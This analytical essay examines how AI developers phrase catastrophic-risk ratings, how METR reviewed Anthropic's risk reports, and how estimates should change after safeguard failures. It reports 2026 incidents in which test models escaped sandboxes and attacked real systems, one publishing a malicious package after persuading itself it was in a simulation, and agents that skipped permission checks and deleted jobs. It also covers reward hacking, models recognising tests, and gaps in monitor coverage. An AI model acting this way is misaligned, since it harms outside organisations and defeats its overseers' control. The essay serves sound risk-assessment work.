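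"Higher than for previous models" is still the most informative of the three phrases, because it shows that the risk rose. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but it was also much more capable and worked with less supervision, and Anthropic judged that the overall risk had gone up. The phrase doesn't indicate how much the risk rose. If "very low" covers everything from 0.01% to 1%, the risk could have risen a hundredfold and still been described as "very low".

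Anthropic doesn't give a percentage for "very low" in any of these ratings. The *Alignment Risk Update* gives one relevant number in a footnote, which explains that a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harm means, for example, a proportional increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood were 2%, a model that raised it to 3% would qualify. The footnote defines how bad a successful act of sabotage would be, not how likely one is.

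Anthropic is fairly open about the state of its evidence. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered them insignificant for a model of that ability, but thought more capable models would require more rigour. Three days after publication, it amended the text to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. The rating stayed the same, but the first version could have given readers too much confidence in the monitoring.

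*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raises its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also grades individual claims, on a range from "very unlikely" to "likely". But readers can't use those grades to check the overall rating, because terms like "low" and "somewhat likely" can't be multiplied as numerical probabilities can.

### "High", "critical" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI and Google mostly rate what a model can do. OpenAI labels capabilities "High" or "Critical", and Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Neither scale gives the chance of a catastrophe. A model with dangerous abilities and excellent safeguards could be "High" on OpenAI's scale and carry a "very low" risk in Anthropic's sense, so the three companies' labels aren't directly comparable.

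Testers can check a model's capability level more directly than they can check a probability of disaster, but descriptions of that level become vague near a threshold. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra is true whether the chance of that rating is 2% or 90%. The statement is a sensible reason to apply stricter safeguards in either case, but it doesn't estimate how likely the rating is.

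The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has to represent experts who disagree, so it describes a wide range of opinion on the loss of human control over AI instead of giving a single estimate. This avoids implying a false consensus but leaves policymakers without a figure to plan around, which is probably unavoidable when experts differ so much.

### Whether the evidence supported the words

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments, and its reviews are the best outside check on whether Anthropic had justified the phrases it used. METR has agreed with the overall rating each time but has been much less satisfied with the reasoning.

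In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without spelling it out in a form that Anthropic's tests would make obvious. METR thought this unlikely and accepted Anthropic's conclusion. However, the review's summary calls the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 "low", while the body calls the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low". Hardly anyone would have noticed the difference in 2025, but by August 2026 "low" and "very low" were separate ratings.

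METR also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant problems with the analysis behind three of Anthropic's four main claims. The weakest claim was that the model was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR marked its agreement as "uncertain". It thought the model's ability to recognise tests weakened the results, and pointed to mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

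Its other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey and made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. Anthropic also had not said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals.

METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities. That record is reasonable evidence that the model lacked some abilities, since thousands of users were trying to find out what it could do, but it is very weak evidence about rare disasters. A model that caused one major incident a month on average, at random times, would still go five weeks without one about a third of the time.

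In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. The danger is that a model could take over scientific work and speed it up beyond people's control. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and the key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most critical review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have chosen that answer even if they put the probability at 40%.

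Five of the 16 participants did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact the other 11. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but thought the procedure could bias the results downwards. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The original review, which METR (2026) recommends over the version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, treats this as a significant problem.

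METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. On the section's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. METR suggested changes that Anthropic could easily have made, such as adding an answer option like "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people write any percentage.

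In October 2026, METR turned to the misalignment section of the August assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums it up as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, whose own criticisms of that section went further.)

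METR had far more access for its November review of the August section on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does. But someone who heard only that the risk was low would miss the second finding, which is more urgent.

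Readers also need to know what METR could see and what Anthropic could remove.

| Text reviewed, and date of review | What METR could see | Redactions and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report and internal review, sample test data, written answers, staff interviews | METR found Anthropic's redactions to its report justified; METR could not publish the answers to its checklist of key assumptions |
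| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | METR accepted all five redactions to Anthropic's report but thought part of one passage could be public |
| February section on automated research, May 2026 | Private supplement, survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations | Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review and did neither |
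| August section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review; it made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change |
| August section on automated research, November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

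More access made the evidence harder to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's conclusions because they can't repeat the reasoning, and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

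*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them.

It's fair to say that METR lacks authority, and its agreement shouldn't count as a regulator's approval. The charge that METR goes easy on Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the May review, in which METR told readers that Anthropic had not made its case. A veto could in principle have hidden worse verdicts, but Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the May review that it was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

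Another weakness is that when METR agrees that a risk is "very low", neither side has defined the phrase. Kent's colleagues had also all agreed on "serious possibility", but they meant different probabilities by it.

### For and against publishing numbers

Numbers let readers compare risk across models, developers and years. They also make an assessor's mistakes easier to find, especially if the assessor puts numbers on intermediate steps, which can be checked sooner. A developer might predict that its monitoring will catch at least 90% of staged sabotage attempts, or that a model will fail at least 95% of a set of week-long projects. METR found the case for Opus 4.6 lacking in falsifiable predictions of this kind.

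Critics reply that a number looks more exact than the evidence behind it. Readers who see "0.2%" may assume that somebody has ruled out 0.1% and 0.4%, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that has never happened. People can also easily repeat a number without the conditions it depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that readers may trust a figure more than they should when no past cases or theory support it.

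The danger of false precision seems somewhat exaggerated, at least for ordinary forecasts. Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events into broad categories like those of the official scales. This made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained information. Those events were far more common than catastrophes, so the result may not apply to a choice between 0.1% and 0.2%.

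Giving a range answers most of the objection. "Between 0.02% and 2%" is clearly imprecise, but it still excludes 10%. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in a series of experiments that giving a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure only slightly, and less than saying in words that the figure was uncertain. This may reassure assessors who fear that such a wide range will make them look incompetent.

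Developers' lawyers may have a stronger reason to prefer adjectives to numbers. If a company writes that its product has a 0.3% chance of contributing to 50 deaths and then releases it, a victim's lawyer can quote the sentence in court as proof that the company knew of the risk. If the company writes 0.003% and is badly wrong, it may face a claim that it misled people. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, which gives investors an interest in its wording.

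Companies describe risk with adjectives because a numerical estimate could be used against them as an admission, but that is a weaker reason for the practice to continue. A company that believes the risk is 0.3% believes it whether or not it writes the number down, and the people exposed to the risk have more use for the number than the company does. Legislators could reduce the problem by preventing honest numerical estimates from being used as admissions. Until they do, a developer could at least print the probability range each phrase covers next to the phrase every time it appears.

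### Rewriting "the risk is very low"

Suppose the developer of the engineering assistant wants to publish this sentence: "The risk of the assistant contributing to a catastrophe is very low." A full version, using the earlier estimates for the assistant and an invented range, might read:

> The chance that version 3 of the assistant will contribute materially to an incident that kills more than 50 people during 2027 is about 0.2% (2 in 1,000), and plausibly anywhere from 0.02% to 2%. This estimate covers use by licensed firms but not theft of the model's weights. It includes a 5% chance that the filters and monitoring will fail for a month. If they work all year, the estimate is 0.04% (0.4 in 1,000). If they fail for a month, the developer will raise the estimate for the year to about 3% (30 in 1,000). The developer will also revise it if version 3 designs a dangerous control scheme in a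 test without expert help, or if an outside reviewer finds a cause of failure missing from the analysis. Confidence in these figures is low, because nobody has measured how often the safeguards fail together and the developer's own staff made the estimates.

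## Revising the estimate after a safeguard fails

The engineering assistant's developer has promised to raise its estimate for the year to about 3% if the filters and monitoring fail for a month. It helps that the developer made this promise before it had a failure to play down. But real breaches seldom match the one in the plan. The filters might be off for a day or a year, or for only some customers, and staff may learn about it long afterwards.

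An assessor can deal with most breaches in five steps:

1. Establish what the failed safeguard left exposed, to whom and for how long.
2. Put a limit on the harm already done, including harm that hasn't shown up yet.
3. Recalculate the risk for as long as the gap stays open.
4. Find out what else the same cause disabled.
5. Decide how far to trust the assessment that missed the problem.

Staff should close the gap as soon as they can, without waiting to learn whether other safeguards share its cause or whether the earlier risk assessment was faulty. They should still investigate both after the fix, because either problem can matter more to next year's risk than the original gap did.

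### A month without filters

Suppose staff discover on 1 July that a software update switched off the assistant's filters and monitoring on 1 June. The assistant commits one harmful act a day on average, and in the earlier example one such act in a thousand becomes a catastrophe when these safeguards are off. The chance of a catastrophe was therefore 0.1% each day and about 3% over the whole of June. It would have been 0.3% if staff had noticed after three days, and about 28% if they had taken eleven months.

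The exposure may have begun before the first known failure. If staff last saw the filters block something on 1 March, and can't show that the June update caused the failure, they should allow for four months of exposure and a chance of about 11%.

No catastrophe has come to light by 1 July, which removes part of June's 3% risk. Some risk remains because, for example, a chemical plant may have installed a flawed control scheme in June that will fail only in winter. If a third of catastrophes would take more than a month to appear, the remaining risk is about 1%. If the records exist, staff can reduce it by rereading June's suggestions and warning the firms that received dangerous ones.

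*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the problem only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

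If repairing the filters takes until 11 July and customers keep using the assistant, the ten extra days add another 1% to the risk. After the repair, the daily risk returns to its old level only if the developer was right about everything else.

### Looking for a shared cause

Take the three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts, with 5% of each one's failures coming from a cause that disables all three. Before anything goes wrong, the chance that all three fail on the same attempt is about 5 in 10,000. Once staff know that one has failed, the chance that all three have failed is a hundred times higher:

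0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.05, or 5%

An assessor who assumed that the safeguards were independent would multiply the failure rates of the other two, get 1 in 10,000, and perhaps put off checking the monitor until next week. A 5% probability is high enough that somebody should check it now.

The 5% chance that the other two safeguards have also failed applies only until staff find the cause. It drops to about 1 in 11,000 if the filter had a fault of its own, and rises to 100% if the filter failed because of a configuration setting that controls all three. A few hours of diagnosis can therefore change the estimate more than months of retesting. If staff find that a setting switched off the filter, they should check everything else that setting affects, including the logs and alarms that would have revealed the problem.

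The failure is also evidence about β, the share of failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose an assessor thought β was equally likely to be 1% or 50%, an average of about 25%. If the first failure anyone investigates has a shared cause, the higher value becomes fifty times as likely as the lower, and the average rises to 49%.

### One failure in 10,000 tests

A breach may be as small as a single bad result in a test. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. After one failure, the assessor has to ask how high the rate p could be and still produce no more than one failure in n tests 5% of the time:

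(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.7/n

The bound rises from 3 to 4.7 in 10,000. A second failure would raise it to 6.3 in 10,000. If the developer's case depended only on this bound, one failure would weaken it moderately.

A single failure should reduce confidence in a safety argument far more when the argument claims a failure rate well below what the tests could confirm. Suppose the developer argues from the design of its safeguards that the assistant fails once in a million uses. Before the tests, an assessor is 90% confident in this argument and thinks that if it is wrong, the rate is 1 in 5,000. The chance of seeing exactly one failure in 10,000 tests is about 1% if the argument is right and 27% if it is wrong. After seeing that result, the assessor should be only about 25% confident in the argument.

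Less trust in the argument also means a higher total risk. In the earlier example, an argument for one in a million with a 1% chance of a flaw, and a risk of 1 in 100 if flawed, gave a total of about 1 in 10,000. If a breach raises the chance of a flaw to 10%, the total becomes

0.000001 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. The total has risen tenfold, although the developer's own calculation still gives one in a million.

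How far a breach should raise the chance of a flaw depends on how surprising it would be if the argument were sound. Say a breach of this kind has a 50% chance of happening in a year if the argument is flawed and a 5% chance if it is sound. After the breach, the chance of a flaw is

(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. If a sound argument implied that such a breach should happen only once in 200 years, the chance of a flaw would rise to about 50%. A developer that openly allowed for a filter outage therefore loses less credibility when one happens than a developer that described its filter as always on.

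### Why a near miss is not a safety margin

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber rings should have sealed. Rings from earlier flights had come back partly eroded. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the disaster, explained in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) why NASA had kept flying despite the erosion.

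On one earlier flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. NASA officials concluded that the seal had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman objected that engineers use "safety factor" to mean something else. A bridge has a safety factor of three if it can carry three times the expected load without damage. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The shuttle's designers had not intended the O-rings to erode, so the erosion showed that nobody fully understood what was happening. NASA had no good reason to expect it to stop a third of the way through the next time.

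The 24 earlier shuttle flights had all returned safely, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

Developers expect some AI safeguards to fail and design the system to handle those failures. If the engineering assistant answers a dangerous request and the filter blocks the answer, the system has worked as designed. But if the filter has been off for months without anyone knowing, the system is in a condition nobody designed it for, like a structure with a cracked beam. A developer that then takes comfort in having had two other safeguards is repeating NASA's mistake of treating the remaining margin as evidence of safety.

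A near miss can raise an assessor's estimate of how often breaches happen while lowering the estimate of how likely each one is to end in catastrophe. Suppose a developer thinks serious breaches happen on average either once every 20 years or once a year, and that each breach has either a 1% or a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe, with both options equally likely in each case. A breach then happens within a year and does no harm. The harmless outcome is slightly more likely under the 1% figure, so the average chance of a catastrophe per breach falls from 10.5% to 9.5%. But the breach itself is much more likely under the once-a-year figure, so the expected number of breaches rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 a year. Overall, the annual risk of a catastrophe rises from roughly 5.5% to 9%.

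The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores such events through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take the plant's risk model, mark whatever failed as failed, leave everything else at its usual chance of failing, and calculate the probability of core damage. For a fault that lasted some time, they calculate how much it added to that probability over that period. An event that scores at least 1 in a million is a "precursor", and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor.

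In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The lining held and there was no accident, but the regulator's analysts scored the event at about 0.6%. On the same scale, the engineering assistant's month without filters would score 3%, which is 30 times the threshold for a significant precursor.

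This score doesn't depend on luck, so it is much more useful than a record of whether anyone was hurt. But calculating it requires a model of everything else that would have to go wrong, and AI developers have little data to build one. Even a score accurate only to the nearest power of ten would help a developer decide which breaches to investigate first.

### Eleven months without a biological filter

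Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from that month until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models.

About 50,000 contractors had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating prepared answers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

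A filter's developer usually tests how many harmful requests it misses, but a filter can also fail because it never runs on a request. A filter that misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks, but doesn't run on 2% of the traffic, fails on about 3% of harmful requests overall. An attacker who knows which traffic it skips can get every request through. thezvi suspects that people who claim to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers may often have sent requests that the classifiers never checked.

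To limit the possible harm, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

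The red-teaming transcripts are the most obvious place where an attack could have been missed. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, and a red-teamer's dangerous questions look like ordinary work. If the 30 transcripts were drawn at random from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, a single real attacker's transcript had a 92% chance of going unread. Even if 34 of the 378 had come from attackers, there was about a 5% chance that the sample missed all of them.

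The review also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, particularly if someone had split a project into many innocent-looking questions. Anthropic argues that the conversations were mostly short, whereas serious help with a weapon would take repeated use over weeks. But the average of 2,700 exchanges per person would have allowed plenty of repeated use, and thezvi points out that an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one answer. Anthropic is probably right that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but more because people who want to make biological weapons are very rare than because of what the review found.

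A rough precursor score takes the gap as given and asks what else would have had to go wrong. Suppose one contractor in a million wanted to carry out a biological attack, the unfiltered model had a 2% chance of providing the help they lacked, and they then had a 20% chance of succeeding. The probability of an attack is

50,000 × 0.000001 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. If one attacker had deliberately taken a job with a vendor to get this access, the probability would be 1 in 250. These inputs are invented, but the comparison shows that the score depends heavily on whether anyone sought out the gap.

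The search for a shared cause found that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of anything they would have flagged, so no reviewer received a warning. In April 2026, Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic ended this access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody obtained the model's weights or customer data.

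Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the platforms. In August, the company corrected the report and raised its February rating of the risk posed by known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

This is a good example of the fifth step, because Anthropic lowered its trust in the assessment as well as fixing the fault. The correction also gives outsiders some evidence of how often these reports are wrong. By August, Anthropic had published only two and had already needed to revise a rating in one. Two reports are far too few to establish an error rate, but after the revision it is hard to defend an estimate as low as 1% for the chance that any one report contains a serious flaw.

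### The evaluation incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without some or all of their usual cyber safeguards.

OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, on 21 July. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, and it described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI detected unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour (AISI, 2026).

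| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models reached real systems | They exploited an unknown flaw in a sealed environment | A setup error had left internet access on | AISI had given them internet access deliberately |
| What they did | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Broke into three organisations' systems in six runs | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
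| How late staff recognised it | A team saw early signs in late May but did not escalate them | About three months after the earliest case | About three days after the first actions |

Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

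Anthropic's incidents did more damage. All three happened in an environment run by the security company Irregular, where each model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data, carrying on even though it recognised that the company was real.

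Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had correctly reasoned that publishing it would be an unacceptable attack if it were connected to the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The third model, an internal prototype, broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better.

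For the first two steps of the procedure, an assessor needs to know how many incidents there were. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents. If the review catches four out of five such incidents, it probably missed about one more. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not fully answered questions about which models, dates and types of test the review covered, or whether it could rule out further incidents.

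The missing details also make the rate hard to interpret. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's 10 in 122 is about 1 in 12, almost 2,000 times as high. Much of this difference probably comes from which runs were counted. AISI gave its agents internet access and set them difficult tasks, whereas Anthropic counted every run that could have obtained access, including those that never did. To estimate how often a model misbehaves once its containment has failed, an assessor would have to count only the runs in which containment had failed.

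The incidents shared several causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Because the cyber safeguards were deliberately off, no other layer was likely to stop an attack once that configuration was wrong. The models' prompts also all contained the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave each model a reason to dismiss evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

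Training is a more plausible shared cause, because it affects a model wherever people use it. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It suspects that the faulty tasks it failed to remove contributed to the incidents. To investigate, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations, so the experiment supports the suspicion but does not show how much of the summer's behaviour came from training.

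Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment as they happen, and has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. These changes should reduce the risk from now on, but they don't affect the risk on 15 July, the date the August rating covers.

### Whether "low" was a large enough change

Anthropic published its August risk report two weeks after disclosing the incidents. It raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents, but said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Axios quotes the company as "less confident" than before in its assessment of Model 2 for automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models.

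Under the assessment-error formula, an assessor can keep an argument and raise the rating without contradiction. The assessor can still believe that the risk is very low if the argument is sound, but now think the argument is more likely to be flawed. Anthropic's explanation fits this pattern.

The change was arguably prudent. Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and all of them were trying to complete their assigned tasks. They broke in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and the harm was very far from catastrophic. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. It raised the rating before it had seen the transcripts of AISI's tests, so it was responding to a warning without having all the facts. A developer that waited until someone had refuted its argument would usually raise its rating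 too late.

Critics think the change was too small. thezvi argues that uncertainty alone would justify at least "low", even for someone who accepted most of Anthropic's claims, and leans towards "medium". One reason is that Anthropic expects to notice if its models seriously misbehave, but it didn't notice these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Casar makes the same point about detection and adds that, as long as Anthropic withholds the logs, outsiders can't check whether the public safeguards would have worked.

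Anthropic's case for mitigation relies on catching at least one of many attempts. In the earlier example of thirty attempts, each with a 10% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one was 96%. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the incidents happened in a category of traffic where Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2%. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of being sampled, the chance of catching at least one in thirty is about 6%, even if the monitor recognises every attempt in its sample. An attempt that takes many steps would be easier to catch, but these incidents took many steps and still went unnoticed for up to three months.

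Anthropic's view of the cause also changed after it set the August rating, so the rating may not fully reflect the later view. On 30 July, before the rating, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By 31 August, it believed they also reflected two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

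Whether one step was enough depends on how large a step is, which Anthropic has not defined. Suppose "very low" means an annual risk of 0.01% to 0.1%, and "low" means 0.1% to 1%. Suppose also that Anthropic's argument gives a risk of 0.01%, that there is a 5% chance the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is flawed.

| Response to the incidents | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk | Rating |
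|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 5% | 1% | 0.06% | Very low |
| The argument is less trustworthy | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | Low |
| Undetected problems would also do more harm | 20% | 10% | 2% | Above low |

One step is about right if the incidents only made the argument less trustworthy, but too small if they also showed that an unknown problem would do much more damage because staff would take months to find it. The incidents are evidence of both, though the third row probably exaggerates the added damage for models that still seem unable to cause a catastrophe on their own.

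"Low" is therefore a defensible rating, but Anthropic's reason for it is incomplete. The company treated the incidents as a source of general uncertainty, but they bear directly on some of its eight claims. Claim 1, that the models lack strong covert capabilities, hardly changes, since the models wrote out even their most damaging reasoning where staff could later read it. Claim 5, that mitigation is likely, becomes much weaker for any activity that the monitors barely covered. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, also weakens, because the models did real damage while trying to pass a test, and none of the eight pathways describes that. Anthropic could have re-rated these claims one at a time to let readers see whether its argument still supported "very low".

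## Setting a safety margin and deciding when to stop

To decide whether to keep running a model, a developer needs more than a risk rating such as "low". It also needs a limit on acceptable risk, a margin below that limit to allow for error, and a rule for what to do when the margin is used up. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical limits for decades, but AI developers mostly have not.

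### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

European and US regulators expect the makers of large passenger aircraft to show that any system failure capable of destroying the aircraft has a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted all such faults together to cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of the total.

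Besides relying on that calculation, the regulators require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks the failure is. The structure must also withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service.

The US benchmark for core damage in a nuclear reactor is once in 10,000 years of operation. The benchmark for a large early release of radioactive material is stricter, at about once in 100,000 years. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation says the annual risk of an accident at a site that kills 100 people or more should not exceed 1 in 100,000, and its long-term objective is 1 in 10 million. Between those two figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The engineering assistant's 0.2% annual chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people would be 200 times the looser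 UK figure.

A developer needs to keep the estimated risk well below such a limit because the estimate could be wrong. The margin also gives the developer time if the risk grows. If the assistant's risk doubled every year, a fivefold margin would last a little over two years.

### The margin in the EU code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to give developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the part of Measure 4.1 that requires signatories to divide each such risk into measurable tiers. Signatories must define the tiers by what a model can do and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may also add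 estimates of risk.

The same measure requires them to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about three things:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model's abilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment, for example if tests failed to draw out everything the model can do, or if similar assessments have been wrong before
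- the safeguards, for example if someone gets round them or switches them off

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, or adding safeguards and assessing it again.

The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A developer could use test scores to calculate one for the first two items. Suppose it considers a model dangerous once the model can solve 60% of a set of hacking challenges. If models gain up to 10 percentage points between rounds of tests, and the tests might understate ability by 15 points, the developer should act at 35%. Most of the 2026 breaches involved the third item, which is harder to include because the chance that a filter is off can't be converted into points on a hacking test.

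It's also unclear how early in a model's life the margin applies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under EU and Californian law, applies to models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models used internally. That wording seems to leave out models still in training, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved a research model OpenAI did not plan to release.

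### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. According to METR, nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. The usual procedure is to test a model for a dangerous ability, add specified safeguards if it has that ability, and stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

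Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability can't be released until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. At "Critical" capability, the same condition applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so the thresholds determine when OpenAI must act but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

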